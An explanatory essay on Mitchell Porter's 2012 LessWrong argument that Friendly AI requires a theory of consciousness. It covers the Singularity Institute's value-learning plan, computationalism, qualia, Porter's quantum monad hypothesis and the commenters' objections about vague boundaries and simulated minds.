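# Mitchell Porter's argument that Friendly AI needs a theory of consciousness

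## The plan for Friendly AI that Porter was answering

In August 2012, Mitchell Porter posted the essay *Friendly AI and the limits of computational epistemology* on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in rationality and the future of artificial intelligence. He argued that designers who take a mind to be nothing more than a computation cannot make an AI reliably good for people. Many of his readers held that view of the mind. They also took seriously the prospect of a machine so much more intelligent than humans that its goals would determine everyone's future. If Porter was right, the people most worried about such a machine were basing their plans on a serious mistake, because an AI meant to prevent suffering has to be able to tell what can suffer.

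The forum called a very powerful AI with good goals "Friendly AI". The term came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) asked what design features would produce a benevolent, or "Friendly", AI. Yudkowsky was a researcher at the Singularity Institute, whose plans Porter was criticising. The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

In a newsletter posted on 6 August, MIRI (2012) announced that Yudkowsky, after a long break from AI research, would write a series for LessWrong called "Open Problems in Friendly AI". Porter posted his essay on 8 August, according to GreaterWrong (2012), an alternative front end for the forum, which lists it with 25 points and 148 comments. He expected that Yudkowsky's framing of the problems would be hard to question once the series was under way, so he treated this as his last chance for some time to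 offer a different one. He was not asking anyone to drop the mathematics, and he believed that much of the "orthodox" thinking would carry over.

The worry was reasonable. Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, had written in *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"* (2012) that he wanted to define the problems as formally as possible, first in a month of posts by Yudkowsky and then in a document by a research team. Formal definitions settle early what a field's terms refer to. But Porter had more time than he thought. Yudkowsky began with a preliminary series, whose posts on truth, causality and logic appear in the Alignment Forum's *Highly Advanced Epistemology 101 For Beginners*. In October 2013 his next actions still included "describe a bunch of open problems", according to *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a transcript from the charitable funder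 Open Philanthropy.

### What a good outcome needs

Porter started from the claim that a good outcome requires the true ontology, the true morality, and victory in the race to build advanced AI. An ontology is an account of what exists and what it is like. For example, someone who believes in ghosts has a different ontology from someone who doesn't, and will sometimes behave differently as a result.

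He illustrated this with an expected-utility maximiser, an idealised agent that picks the action *a* with the highest value of Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), summed over the possible outcomes *o*. P is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U is how much the agent values that outcome. A mistaken ontology makes the list of outcomes and their probabilities wrong, and a mistaken morality makes U wrong. An agent with both right still fails if a cleverer rival with other goals obstructs it. Ontology and morality are also less separate than the formula suggests, because U assigns values only to the listed outcomes. No choice of U will make an agent care about pain if nothing in its picture of the world corresponds to pain.

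Some readers disputed the list. One commenter rejected the idea of a "true ontology", arguing that everyone describes reality from inside some context and has no access to a view from outside. In reply, a commenter defending Porter's position conceded that foundations might be unreachable, but saw no proof of this and so no reason to stop looking. Another commenter thought that "winning the intelligence race" misplaced the difficulty, and that the hard part would be winning with a design from the much narrower range of AIs that can rewrite themselves cleanly and stay Friendly.

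### The Institute's plan as Porter reconstructed it

Porter then set out how he thought the Institute would approach each item, in what he called a "tentative reconstruction". For physics, he expected its researchers to work from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality. They favored a "timeless" version, which treats the flow of time as an appearance, and they might add the physicist Max Tegmark's idea that every mathematical structure exists. Porter had campaigned against many-worlds dogmatism on the forum for years, but this part of the plan did not especially worry him, because someone would have to state the competing theories far more precisely than anyone had in the forum's debates before an AI could judge between them. The disagreement would then become a choice between exact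 models that evidence could settle.

The hypothesis about consciousness that came with the physics worried him much more. According to it, an algorithm can "feel like something from inside", and conscious experience is nothing more than that.

The idea rests on the state machine, which is a set of possible states with a rule for moving from one to the next. In a turnstile, for example, a coin changes the state from locked to unlocked, and a push changes it back. The same description fits a steel turnstile, a simulated one, and a counter that someone slides around a sheet of paper. Functionalism similarly defines a mental state by its causal role, so pain, for instance, is the state that injury produces and that makes a creature flinch and keep away next time. Computationalism is the version of functionalism that takes this role to be computational, so the right program would be conscious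 on any hardware. One commenter gave the standard example, saying that computationalists assume a precise enough emulation of a brain, with suitable input and output, would behave and experience as the living brain does, even though it is only machine code running on transistors.

The hypothesis has to account for qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as the way a ripe tomato looks red or a burnt finger hurts. Porter objected that even a complete description of states and transitions leaves out qualia.

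The plan relied heavily on the short phrase "from inside", which echoes the title of Yudkowsky's essay "How an Algorithm Feels From Inside". A commenter objected that people kept linking to that essay as if it were about qualia, when it is about dissolving confused questions. Another replied that the essay does deal with one quale, the intuitive feeling of holding a correct answer, but not with which physical systems can have qualia. If that is right, the plan took a position on consciousness without much theory behind it.

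For morality, the plan as Porter understood it was to reconstruct the procedure that people actually use to make choices, by studying the human genome, the brain and behaviour. Researchers expected to find something definite, a kind of algorithm that belongs to the species as much as any organ does. It would vary a little from person to person because of biology, and experience and culture would fill in a good deal of it.

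That procedure would give the values people act on, which are often not the ones they would like to have. Porter's reconstruction therefore idealises the procedure by its own standards. When a smoker lights a cigarette and despises the habit, the same mental processes produce both the craving and the disapproval, so they already contain some of what is needed to correct themselves. The AI's values would be what remains after the procedure has repeatedly corrected itself in this way.

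Readers recognised coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) in Porter's essay, though the essay does not name it. CEV is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should pursue what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Suppose a thirsty man asks for water from a well that he doesn't know is contaminated. An AI that followed his extrapolated wish, rather than his stated one, would find him clean water. This case is easy because everyone agrees about what contamination is. CEV gets harder when "knowing more" includes knowing the answer to a disputed philosophical question, because somebody or something has to decide what the answer is.

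Porter thought the Institute could hope either to build the first general AI itself or to persuade whoever did to adopt its prescriptions. It had people who understood AIXI, a mathematical model of a universally capable agent, and it had contacts among AI researchers. He also thought it was inclined to hand the hardest questions to an early AI or to simulated human researchers, which was his second objection to the plan after the one about ontology. *So You Want to Save the World*, an earlier overview of the research problems, had asked which of them biological humans would have to solve and which a successful Friendly AI could solve alone or with the help of human "uploads", people whose minds run as software. Porter had once held a third objection, that the Institute put too much into teaching rationality, but he dropped it because a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality,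 was taking over that work.

Several commenters praised Porter's reconstruction of the plan, including some who had no sympathy for the argument that followed. One upvoted the essay for its "accurate and concise summary" of the Institute's big picture, then dismissed the argument about qualia as a category error. Another called the first half excellent and compact. A third found Porter hard to understand but voted for the summary anyway and asked whether an insider could confirm it, so not all of this praise is evidence that the summary was accurate.

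Muehlhauser's proposal is better evidence, since he wrote it before Porter's essay and for other purposes. His list of open problems includes deriving utility functions from psychologically realistic models of how people decide, and formalising the extrapolation of values. Together, these two problems nearly match Porter's account of the morality plan. The list also includes two extensions of Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. He does not name consciousness, though he says there are several other problems. The weakest part of Porter's summary is probably the enthusiasm for outsourcing. A commenter who otherwise defended the Friendly AI programme claimed to have been "publicly and repeatedly skeptical" of making an AI answer philosophical questions that its designers could not.

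### Earlier versions of the argument

By then Porter had been refining this picture for nearly three years. In *How to get that Friendly Singularity* (2009), a post that GreaterWrong (2009) dates to 10 October, he offered what he called an approximation to Yudkowsky's master plan, or "what my Inner Eliezer thinks". The first premise is that strongly superhuman intelligence will arrive this century unless a technological disaster ends civilisation first (Porter himself gave it at most twenty years before "the endgame"). The next is that when intelligences with different values conflict, the more intelligent one wins, so human values will last only if the AI that grows into a superintelligence holds them from the start.

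Nothing guarantees that an AI will be friendly. In an expected-utility maximiser, the component that specifies the goal is separate from the one that works out how to reach it, so the agent will pursue any goal it can parse, just as a calculator will try to evaluate whatever is typed in. The designers must therefore find whatever acts as a utility function in human decision-making, idealise it, and keep it stable while the AI improves itself. The quickest way is to have the AI first work out the human utility function, with safeguards to stop it from killing off humanity in the process, and then turn itself into the ideal moral agent that the answer describes. Porter admitted that he might be wrong to attribute this last step to Yudkowsky.

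Porter thought well of the plan. He called it a well-defined research programme and saw nothing clearly nonsensical in it. His amendments made his a "minority view". The practical one was that human neuroscientists and decision theorists should start on the problem of human values themselves and not simply leave it to a machine. The others concerned ontology in general and consciousness in particular. He thought that physics, as scientists then conceived it, excluded consciousness by construction.

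Porter proposed to repair this by starting with phenomenology, the study of experience as it appears to the person having it. The central figure in this tradition is the philosopher Edmund Husserl. Someone standing in front of a house sees only the façade but experiences it as part of a whole house with a back. A phenomenologist tries to describe this difference between what is in view and what the viewer takes to be there, without referring to retinas or neurons. Porter wanted to use this method to work out what sort of thing a conscious self appears to be, and only then reinterpret physics so that it allowed for such a thing.

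A commenter objected that a brain that can reorder events cannot arrive at an accurate ontology of the self by watching itself. People who touch a hot dish, for example, remember feeling the burn and then pulling the hand away, but the reflex runs through the spine and the hand moves before the damage signal reaches the brain. A reply defending the post accepted the example and said that correction should run both ways, since people can also draw mistaken conclusions about consciousness from their beliefs about physics. That seems a fair answer, but it means that introspection cannot be the final authority on consciousness, and Porter's programme needed it to be at least a very strong one.

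Forum readers were less receptive to the physics he proposed. Five days after the October post, he published "How to think like a quantum monadologist", which GreaterWrong lists at minus 17 points with 268 comments. He uses "monad" to mean a physically elementary entity that has no parts arranged in space but whose inner state can be complex enough to be a mind.

Porter returned to the subject in "Personal research update", which GreaterWrong dates to 29 January 2012. In its one-sentence opening synopsis, he proposed that brains do quantum computation and that each self is a "tensor factor" of such a system. A tensor factor is, roughly, a part of a quantum system that has a complete state of its own, separate from the state of everything else. Porter suggested that a self is one large factor that does not divide any further. He allowed that the details might be wrong, but thought this closer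 to the truth than any classical account, and he warned that Friendly AI would go wrong "unless we get the ontology of consciousness right".

The synopsis combines two claims, that the brain has interesting quantum physics in it and that Friendly AI depends on what consciousness is. The second might be true even if the first is false. Porter separated them himself in August. He wrote that the monads were a subject to take up with neuroscientists, biophysicists and people who work on the foundations of quantum theory. He wanted AI researchers to agree to a narrower claim, that "computational epistemology" leaves out part of what there is to know about a mind. Computational epistemology was his name for gaining knowledge only by finding the simplest state machine that could have produced the data.

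## Porter's case that computation cannot reveal what experience is

Porter thought computational epistemology worked well for physics. Someone who studies the tracks that particles leave in a detector, and looks for the simplest rule that would produce them, is using it properly. He objected to relying on it alone to understand minds. He made the argument partly in *Friendly AI and the limits of computational epistemology* and partly in replies to commenters, and he never numbered the steps, but it comes to something like this:

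1. Experience is part of reality, so its qualities, such as the hurt of a burn, are part of reality too.
2. Physical and computational descriptions give only states and the causal relations between them.
3. Descriptions of that kind leave out what any of the states is like.
4. So an AI that learns only such descriptions cannot discover that one of the states is pain.
5. People can know this, because they are conscious and have felt pain.

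Porter concluded that a conscious being must have some way of knowing things that goes beyond computational epistemology.

Few readers disputed that experience is real, though one commenter came close by calling qualia "theoretical tools" of the theories that minds implement. On that view, a person who reports a red sensation is applying a theory that could be wrong. Porter treated the existence of consciousness as a plain fact, so his argument does little to persuade anyone who doubts it.

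Steps 2 and 3 start from the common impression that computational models, which deal in inputs, outputs and computations, leave out sensations. The computer scientist Drew McDermott writes that he might be able to build a computer that tells red things from green ones, but that at first glance neither color would look "a certain way" to the computer. McDermott describes this as a first impression, but Porter needs it to remain true of even the best possible computational theory.

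Porter thought people neglected the problem because they had too few views of reality to choose from. He used "materialism" for the belief that the current physical inventory of the world is complete, and "platonism" for the belief that reality is made of mathematical abstractions, as when someone says that the universe is a computer program. He found no qualia in either. People then try to bring the mind back by treating a program's states as being *about* something, as thoughts are. Porter thought this was only an analogy with conscious beings, whose thoughts really do have meaning. A commenter replied that people treat one another the same way, and that adults work hard to teach children to do it.

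### What renaming the states shows

An example, which is not Porter's own, makes step 4 easier to check. A machine has three states, called injury, pain and withdrawal. Touching something hot puts it into the first state, and it then moves through the other two. An observer records the heat, the cries and the arm movements, and looks for the simplest machine that would produce that record.

| State | New name | What the observer records | Next state |
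|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | X | Nothing | Pain (Y) |
| Pain | Y | A cry | Withdrawal (Z) |
| Withdrawal | Z | The arm held back | Withdrawal (Z), or injury (X) if it touches heat again |

Let δ(*s*, *i*) be the state of machine M that follows *s* when the input is *i*, and let λ(*s*) be what the observer records in state *s*. Renaming the states with *r* gives a second machine, M′, with δ′(*r*(*s*), *i*) = *r*(δ(*s*, *i*)) and λ′(*r*(*s*)) = λ(*s*). Given the same inputs, the two machines move through matching states and produce the same record. So P(data | M) = P(data | M′), and by Bayes' theorem no amount of data changes the odds between M and M′.

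A preference for simplicity doesn't help either. Solomonoff induction gives a program of *n* bits a weight of about 2^−*n*, so adding a 20-bit note that "Y is pain" would cut a program's weight by a factor of about a million without improving its predictions.

This shows that structure does not determine inner nature. A fire alarm whose sensor trips a siren and then a sprinkler could go through the same sequence of states, and nobody thinks the siren feels pain. But being able to rename the states proves little, since a physicist could also rename mass and charge, and nobody would conclude that physics had left out mass. A computationalist can accept the example and answer that three states are far too few, and that in something as complicated as a brain, whatever has all of pain's causes and effects is pain under any name. The example can't settle that disagreement, because the disagreement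 is about what pain is.

Even if computation cannot reveal what experience is, an AI might still act well. A color-blind driver can stop at a red light by knowing that red is at the top, although this method fails if the lights are mounted in an unfamiliar order. Similarly, an AI instructed to keep creatures out of state Y could do so without knowing what Y is like. To show that such an AI would be dangerous, Porter needs the further premise that an AI must know the inner nature of a state, or at least something that depends on it, to act well.

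### What the AI cannot learn and what its designers may get wrong

Porter makes the strong claim that an AI using only computational epistemology cannot "bootstrap to a deeper ontology". He thinks that however much it improves its model of causes, it will never discover that some of those causes are experiences. One commenter called this "probably true but unproven", which seems fair if proving it means ruling out every other way an AI might reason.

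Porter's weaker claim is that designers may hold a false theory of mind and build it into the AI as a starting assumption. He thought this much more likely than their building in false physics, which an AI could correct by comparing predictions. Suppose the designers build in a rule that something can suffer if and only if it runs a certain program. If the rule is wrong, the AI may still predict every movement and cry correctly, so nothing it observes will prompt it to reconsider.

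The weaker claim doesn't require computationalism to be false. An AI would have the same problem if its designers wrongly assumed that only biological brains can suffer, or wrongly assumed Porter's own theory. A commenter defending Porter read the essay as making this weaker claim, saying that nobody knows whether state machines have qualia and that assuming an answer could have serious consequences. This is the better argument for caution because it depends only on our being uncertain which theory is true.

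Another commenter thought it was far too early to ask which beliefs to program into an AI, and that any beliefs not essential to its friendliness would change as it learned. Porter replied that computational epistemology can validly produce a state-machine model, but that the model does not specify how its states feel, or whether they feel like anything.

Porter conceded in these exchanges that a world with qualia would still contain things with states that cause other states, so computational models would still apply. He expected the process that involves qualia to be computable, in the sense that a computer could simulate it. His argument therefore differs from the claim that brains solve problems no computer can.

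He also agreed that people could tell an AI which states are pain. Even without any mental life of its own, such an AI might then work out what sort of state machine could feel "meta-meta-pain", his name for an experience no human has had or imagined. But he didn't think it would really know that being in that state hurts. A conscious AI might know, because it might be able to feel pain itself.

These concessions limit the strong claim to an unconscious AI that has only causal models to work from. If people supply the labels, the danger is that they will supply the wrong ones, which is the weaker claim.

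### Could an AI find out anyway?

One commenter suggested that an AI could search at random through a space of possible ontologies, then through a space of such spaces, and so on. Given enough time, it should reach any ontology a human mind can. Porter answered that computational epistemology forms "a closed circle" with state-machine materialism, his name for the view that reality consists only of things with states and their causal relations. He argued that an AI inside the circle could not get from physical causes to pain unless someone told it that a particular state was pain.

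The renaming example supports Porter here. A long enough search will find the hypothesis that Y is pain, but also the hypotheses that Y is an itch and that Y is nothing at all, and all of them predict the same cries. The AI needs some reason to prefer one, and the commenter didn't supply it. But people also choose between theories on grounds other than prediction, such as how well their beliefs fit together. Porter showed only that an AI doing this would be using more than computational epistemology as he defined it, not that an AI couldn't do it.

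A more practical suggestion was that the AI could study what makes people say "I think I have qualia". If Porter was right that special electrons in the brain are the key to qualia, those electrons ought to be among the causes. Porter replied that the AI could at most arrive at the idea of whatever physical thing makes humans talk about how things appear to them, and that it would not spontaneously see the significance of what it had found. He allowed a remote possibility that an AI with suitable guidance could solve the problem before humans did, by building an extremely detailed causal model of human thought. But he thought the project was doomed if the people guiding it also ignored what they knew from their own experience.

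Porter rejected epiphenomenalism, the view that experience has no effects, so he had to accept that pain is one of the causes of people's talk about pain. An AI that traced the causes of that talk back far enough would therefore find the right thing in the brain and would lack only the knowledge of what it was.

It is also unclear whether talk about experience is good evidence of it. *P-Zombies Would Report Qualia*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes Yudkowsky's argument that an observer with perfect physical knowledge of a region of space would notice people discussing their qualia at length and conclude that they very probably had them, since beings without qualia would be extraordinarily unlikely to behave this way. The post argues instead that beings without qualia, such as "p-zombies" (hypothetical beings physically just like people but without experience), would also talk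 about the "mysterious redness of red."

Porter partly agreed with the post. He didn't believe in zombies that are physically identical to people, but he thought an unconscious simulation of himself would say what he says, with some unconscious part playing the role that consciousness plays in him. On his account, then, tracing talk about consciousness to its cause would lead to consciousness in humans but not in software that imitates them. An AI could easily tell a brain from a computer, but it would need a theory of consciousness to know whether the difference mattered.

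Another objection was that the AI's mistake might not be permanent. A commenter suspected that even an AI with no humanlike feeling might reject computationalism if computationalism is false. Porter did not answer this in the thread, and parts of his own position support the objection. He thought the conscious part of the brain must affect what people think and say, so an AI studying brains might well discover that the usual account of neurons was missing something. That discovery would count against one theory of how the brain works, but it would not show that the missing part was where the pain is, since a program could model that part too. The commenter did not explain how the AI would learn this.

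The reader who had rejected any "true ontology" argued that Porter was using the wrong tool. He compared searching a state-machine description for pain to examining someone's head with a hammer to find out their favorite color, or reading the encrypted bits on a DVD and complaining that there was no film. The DVD comparison is good, but it helps Porter at least as much. Someone decoding an unknown disc has to know what a film looks like to tell when the decoding has worked, and Porter claimed that only a being that has had experiences has the equivalent knowledge of pain.

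### Phenomenology as the method

If people know something about experience that computation leaves out, they need a disciplined way to study it. Porter's candidate was still Husserl's phenomenology.

In the 2012 thread, Porter gave the example of seeing and hearing the same person. The experience includes visual and auditory sensations, a concept of the person, and a belief that both kinds of sensation have the same external cause. A phenomenologist can look more closely at any of these, for instance by asking how colors differ from one another or where one's own thoughts seem to happen. Guesses about hidden mechanisms don't count as answers. If nothing in the experience shows what produced a thought, the finding is that no cause was apparent. Porter recommended learning to think like a "systematic solipsist", someone who supposes for a while that appearances are all there is, and asks what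 exists in that case, before returning to the science.

Porter knew most of his readers would see no connection between Husserl's vocabulary and a brain that works as a neural network. He agreed there was none and took this as evidence against the neural-network picture, though it could equally be evidence against the vocabulary. One commenter was not aware of any "phenomenological data" that contradicted computationalism. Porter's main example was the unity of experience, meaning that sights, sounds and thoughts all happen to one person at once. He combined this example with a separate argument about vague boundaries.

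Porter compared phenomenology to string theory, as "a strong candidate for the final answer", but admitted that he had not reproduced and verified its claims himself. His confidence in the method therefore went well beyond any results he could show his readers.

### Monads as the hypothesis

Porter wanted to know how the phenomenological and physical descriptions of a person could describe the same thing. The physical description contains particles related by distances, such as "located 3 angstroms apart". The phenomenological description contains colors and thoughts, with relations such as belonging to a common perception. He didn't see how anyone could identify an arrangement of particles in space with an experience.

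He had been working on this for years. In 2005 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested that a program with the right cognitive structures would get qualia "for free". Porter (2005), in *The return of the revenge of qualia, part VI*, replied that anyone who believes in both qualia and matter has at least three options:

- **Identity theory:** qualia are material entities of some sort.
- **Property dualism:** qualia are an aspect of matter that physics has not yet covered.
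- **Substance dualism:** qualia are not material at all.

By 2012 he thought conventional materialists could hope for property dualism at best, an issue he had raised that January in *Does functionalism imply dualism?* He proposed monads as a way to keep the identity theory. If physics contained single entities with complicated inner states, and the structure of those states matched the structure of experience, then a mind could be one of those entities.

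Quantum mechanics appealed to Porter because it allows complexity that doesn't come from putting parts together. Entangled particles have a joint state that no list of separate states can reproduce. In 2009 he illustrated this with three qubits, the simplest quantum systems, in the state |011⟩ + |101⟩ + |110⟩ (leaving out a constant). The first two terms can be factored as (|01⟩ + |10⟩)|1⟩. If a thing is whatever has its own state, the factored expression describes two things, a pair and a single qubit. Porter proposed treating the pair as one monad with a richer state, and a conscious self as a far larger monad.

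Porter suggested that the self might be a mass of entangled electrons in the brain, somewhere with a mechanism to protect it from decoherence, the process by which contact with the surroundings destroys quantum effects. A commenter asked what these electrons do that no state machine could do. Porter replied that something with qualia would still be a state machine. His idea was that the "electrons" *are* qualia. The physical concept of an electron does not include this, so an AI reasoning only from physics and computation would not discover it.

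Porter used a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state by fixed rules, to explain the difference between a monad and a simulation of one. In the best-known example, the Game of Life, each cell is either on or off. Porter imagined an automaton in which a single cell's state could be a binary tree, which branches in two at each fork. One cell might go from (X(XX)) to (XX) to ((XX)X), where each X is the end of a branch and each pair of brackets joins two branches. The trees could be any depth, so one cell with no spatial parts could have an enormously complicated state. He suggested that some of those states might be experiences or thoughts.

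Suppose that many cells in simple states simulate one cell in a complicated state. One cell might stand for a bracket and the next for an X, so that a long row spells out the tree. With suitable rules, the row will go through the same steps as the single cell, so the two are the same state machine. But no cell in the row has the complicated state. Porter described this as a network of a billion simple monads simulating a single complex monad, and he thought that only the complex monad would be conscious.

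He reasoned that an experience is a state of one entity, whereas the row is many entities whose states someone could read together as a tree. He also thought that nobody could specify how simulations and experiences were supposed to correspond. He mentioned the debates about simulations that run on giant look-up tables, and about "dust theory", on which the successive moments of a simulated mind could be scattered across the multiverse without being causally connected. The automaton example clarifies his position but gives a computationalist little reason to accept it. It shows that one complicated thing and many simple things can follow the same rules, but Porter has to add that only the one complicated thing could have an experience.

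Porter described his writing on the physics as speculative, and idiosyncratic even by the standards of quantum theories of mind. He expected biophysics to be the real test, and predicted that a respectable quantum neurobiology would one day exist. He wrote that the entanglement idea "may be right or wrong" and was logically independent of his claim that physics and computation alone cannot define consciousness. If the biophysics did not support the idea, he would rather try to make dualism work than deny that consciousness exists.

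## The computationalist reply and the problem of vague boundaries

Computationalists can agree with Porter that a circuit diagram or a table of states doesn't mention pain, but they deny that this is a defect. In the thread under *Friendly AI and the limits of computational epistemology*, one commenter called his argument a category error, like thinking that our knowledge of integrated circuits is incomplete because it can't explain Java classes. In the programming language Java, a class is a template for one kind of object, such as a bank account. An engineer could describe every voltage in a bank's computer without mentioning an account. The accounts would still be there, and explaining them wouldn't require discovering a new kind of electron.

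Another commenter pointed out that someone could describe the thousand brightest objects in the night sky without mentioning the Evening Star, which would still be on the list as Venus. Likewise, a description can leave out the word "qualia" and still cover things that have them. Porter answered that he had only outlined an argument in that passage. That's fair, but the objection defeats the simplest version of his case, which infers what the world must contain directly from what the description omits.

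The weak point in the comparison with circuits is that a pattern of voltages is a bank account only because of what the software does with it and what people use the software for. Porter thought that people have their experiences intrinsically, whatever anyone makes of their behavior. If he was right, pain is a different kind of thing from a bank account. Even a commenter who thought of redness as something like an object in a C++ program admitted that it "sticks in my craw to say this", but could find no coherent objection to the idea.

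### Simulated philosophers

A different argument for computationalism starts from what people say about consciousness. One commenter claimed that if the word "consciousness" refers to anything, it refers to something that human philosophers share with accurate simulations of them. In that case, one of these must be true:

- Nobody can accurately simulate a human philosopher.
- Simulated philosophers are conscious.
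- "Consciousness" doesn't refer to anything.

Philosophers presumably write about consciousness because of something going on in them. An accurate simulation of a philosopher would write the same books, apparently for the same reasons, so it is natural to think that the simulation is conscious too.

Porter agreed that a totally accurate simulation ought to reach the philosopher's conclusions, although he thought one would be incredibly hard to build. But since he also thought an unconscious simulation could say the same things, he had to reject the claim that "consciousness" refers to something the philosopher and the simulation share. A flight simulator shows why he might reject it, since a set of numbers causes a simulated pilot to report turbulence, but "turbulence" still refers to moving air.

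A computationalist can answer that simulating some processes also carries them out. A simulated calculator that adds 2 and 3 really does add them. The trilemma works if consciousness is like addition and fails if it is like turbulence, which is what the two sides already disagreed about.

A commenter asked Porter whether he would change his mind if an upload running on an ordinary computer passed very carefully designed tests of its humanity, and whether any observation could prove him wrong. Porter called uploads a distraction and said that the relevant evidence would come from studying the human brain. His answer is consistent, but it implies that no conversation with an upload could settle whether it was conscious.

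It is also hard to see why evolution would favor consciousness if an unconscious part of the brain could do the same job. Porter compared consciousness to magnetite, a mineral that may help birds navigate. Evolution may explain why a bird has magnetite, but physics explains why magnetite can be magnetic. Similarly, he thought evolution may have kept the conscious part of the brain because its structure is useful for reflection. He accepted that evolution elsewhere might have produced intelligent creatures that are not conscious.

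### Replacing a brain piece by piece

The philosopher David Chalmers's fading qualia argument makes such creatures harder to believe in. Suppose a surgeon replaces someone's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. The person ends up with an electronic brain, and their behavior never changes along the way.

If that brain feels nothing, then experience either vanished suddenly, when the surgeon replaced one particular neuron, or faded gradually. If it faded, the person would at some point look at a tomato, have a faint pinkish experience, and sincerely report a vivid red. Chalmers found it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about their own experience, or that a single neuron could make all the difference. He concluded that experience probably survives the whole operation. In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen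 (2024) calls this perhaps the strongest argument that a conscious system needn't be made of any particular material, as long as its parts have the right causal relations.

Porter's view lets him accept the sudden loss. If a conscious mind is a single monad, replacing the neurons that send it signals would not affect experience, which would end all at once when the monad itself was replaced. This is less arbitrary than making consciousness depend on one ordinary neuron. But it works only if brains contain such a monad, and Porter had no biological evidence that they do.

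### How many molecules make a flash of red

Porter's main argument against computationalism in the thread adapts the sorites puzzle and doesn't require monads. In the puzzle, someone removes grains from a heap of sand one by one, and no single removal seems to stop it being a heap.

Suppose that a flash of red in someone's visual field depends on many copies of some molecule acting together. Porter imagined 1,000 people, numbered by how many copies are active in each. Person 1 definitely doesn't see the flash and person 1,000 definitely does, but it's unclear whether person 569 does.

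Functionalists often say there needn't be an exact threshold. Porter replied that person 569 would then neither have the experience nor lack it, which he considered absurd.

Computationalists could draw an exact line instead. But functional states depend on what large numbers of particles do, so drawing an exact line means settling questions that make no difference to how the brain works. Porter imagined a rule on which 4,000 firing color neurons produce one shade of red and 4,001 produce another. Computationalists would also have to decide whether a cell needs nine or ten of the right receptors to count as a color neuron, and whether a signal that dies out partway along a nerve fiber counts as firing. He took the arbitrariness of these choices as evidence against the whole approach.

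Porter had no objection to vagueness elsewhere. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, because baldness is a rough judgment. He said much the same of transistors, the tiny switches in a computer. If a transistor reliably acts as a 0 with no electrons present and as a 1 with 1,000, it might be unreliable with 569, and engineers only need to make sure that this hardly ever happens. Calling it a 0 or a 1 describes its behavior, so once they know how it behaves there is nothing more to find out. But Porter thought there was a further fact about person 569, namely whether that person sees red.

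He defended this with an analogy from physics. An electron might have one position, different positions in different worlds, or no position at all, but it can't have a position without having a particular one. Similarly, he argued, every experience is a particular experience, even if the person having it doesn't notice all the details. This is plausible for experiences that exist, but it doesn't show that there is always a fact about whether one exists, which the argument about person 569 also requires.

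Yudkowsky had already considered a similar puzzle and was willing to accept the answer Porter found absurd. His April 2008 post "The Conscious Sorites Paradox" suggested that asking exactly when one quantum world splits into two may be like asking when a shrinking pile of sand stops being a heap, and that there may be no definite answer even for someone inside the world. He noted that the puzzle doesn't depend on quantum physics, since engineers could build flat, sentient computers that split down their thickness. A reader later suggested that a half-split being might count as 1.5 people, though Porter would presumably have asked what each half was experiencing.

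### A computer made of planets

One commenter suggested that experience might be an objective structural property of a physical system, and Porter asked for an example. The commenter described a universe of Newtonian particles in which the distances between particles have exact ratios. Porter then imagined a computer built in this universe.

Each bit is a heavy body that may or may not have a smaller mass in orbit around it. To read the bit, the computer sends in a light probe. If the orbit is occupied, the probe swings around the heavy body and goes back the way it came, which counts as a 1. If the orbit is empty, the probe flies straight through, which counts as a 0.

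A probe that turns only 90 degrees probably hasn't returned, but one that turns 179.999999 degrees surely has, if the computer can tolerate any error at all. Somewhere between those angles the bit stops being a 1, and where this happens depends on the system that receives the probe, because some arrangements of masses would catch it over a wider range of angles than others. Every position and angle in this universe is exact, but at some angles it is vague whether the bit is a 1.

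The best reply in the thread explains why this vagueness needn't trouble a working computer. Its author was probably the commenter whom another participant called "Tyrrell". Let Σ be all the states a physical system could be in, and let T(σ) be the state that physics produces from σ at the next step. Let M be a state machine that moves from state *s* to state δ(*s*). The system computes as M if there is a smaller set of working states Σ′, and a map *f* from Σ′ to the states of M, such that:

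- whenever σ is in Σ′, T(σ) is in Σ′ too
- *f*(T(σ)) = δ(*f*(σ))

The second condition means that we get the same answer whether we let the physics run for a step and then read off the computational state, or read off the state first and then apply the program's rule.

In a transistor, for example, all states with fewer than 50 electrons might map to 0 and all states with more than 950 to 1. The commenter called such groups "isolated islands", separated by a wide range of states that belong to neither. A system that keeps ending up in those intermediate states isn't a computer of this kind, so a real computer is never in a vague computational state.

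The commenter thought that if cosmic rays knocked a brain into a channel, most of the resulting states would be inert mush with no qualia, though some might have them. If this happened regularly, the commenter argued, we should think of the brain as more like a bowl of soup than a computer. Since it doesn't, the commenter saw no need to worry.

This is a good account of why computers work, but it doesn't explain what someone in one of the channels would feel. Porter had written elsewhere in the thread that a theory of qualia must give an answer for every physically possible state, however rare. The commenter agreed that a final theory should do so, but was less certain than Porter.

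Another problem with the definition is that its first condition has to hold only in the circumstances "where we wish to apply our computational model". Our wishes can settle whether a box of gears is a calculator, but not whether somebody is in pain. A computationalist would need something in the system itself to determine the right circumstances.

### Degrees of experience and overlapping boundaries

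The commenter next suggested that having qualia might be a matter of degree. Several others said that their own experience didn't seem all-or-nothing. Suppose the flash of red has no intensity up to 200 molecules, and then gains 1/800 of full strength with each extra molecule. Person 569 has the experience at about 46 percent of full strength (369/800), and nobody is in between having it and not having it.

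Porter had already accepted that a continuous range of physical states might correspond to a continuous range of experiences, provided that the correspondence was exact. He also distinguished weak experiences from partly existing ones, since even a very faint experience of red exists fully. The commenter, however, meant a state that only just counts as having experience at all, and perhaps one that human brains never enter. Porter asked what that could mean, and observed that some differences, such as whether a shape is topologically a closed loop, don't come in degrees.

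The commenter gave a good example of how a property can be both all-or-nothing and a matter of degree. A network is either connected or not, but a connected network may be held together by a single link or by thousands. If experience works like this, it has a sharp boundary, and the cases just past that boundary are only barely cases of experience. I think this answers the charge that functionalism *must* leave it indeterminate whether person 569 has experiences.

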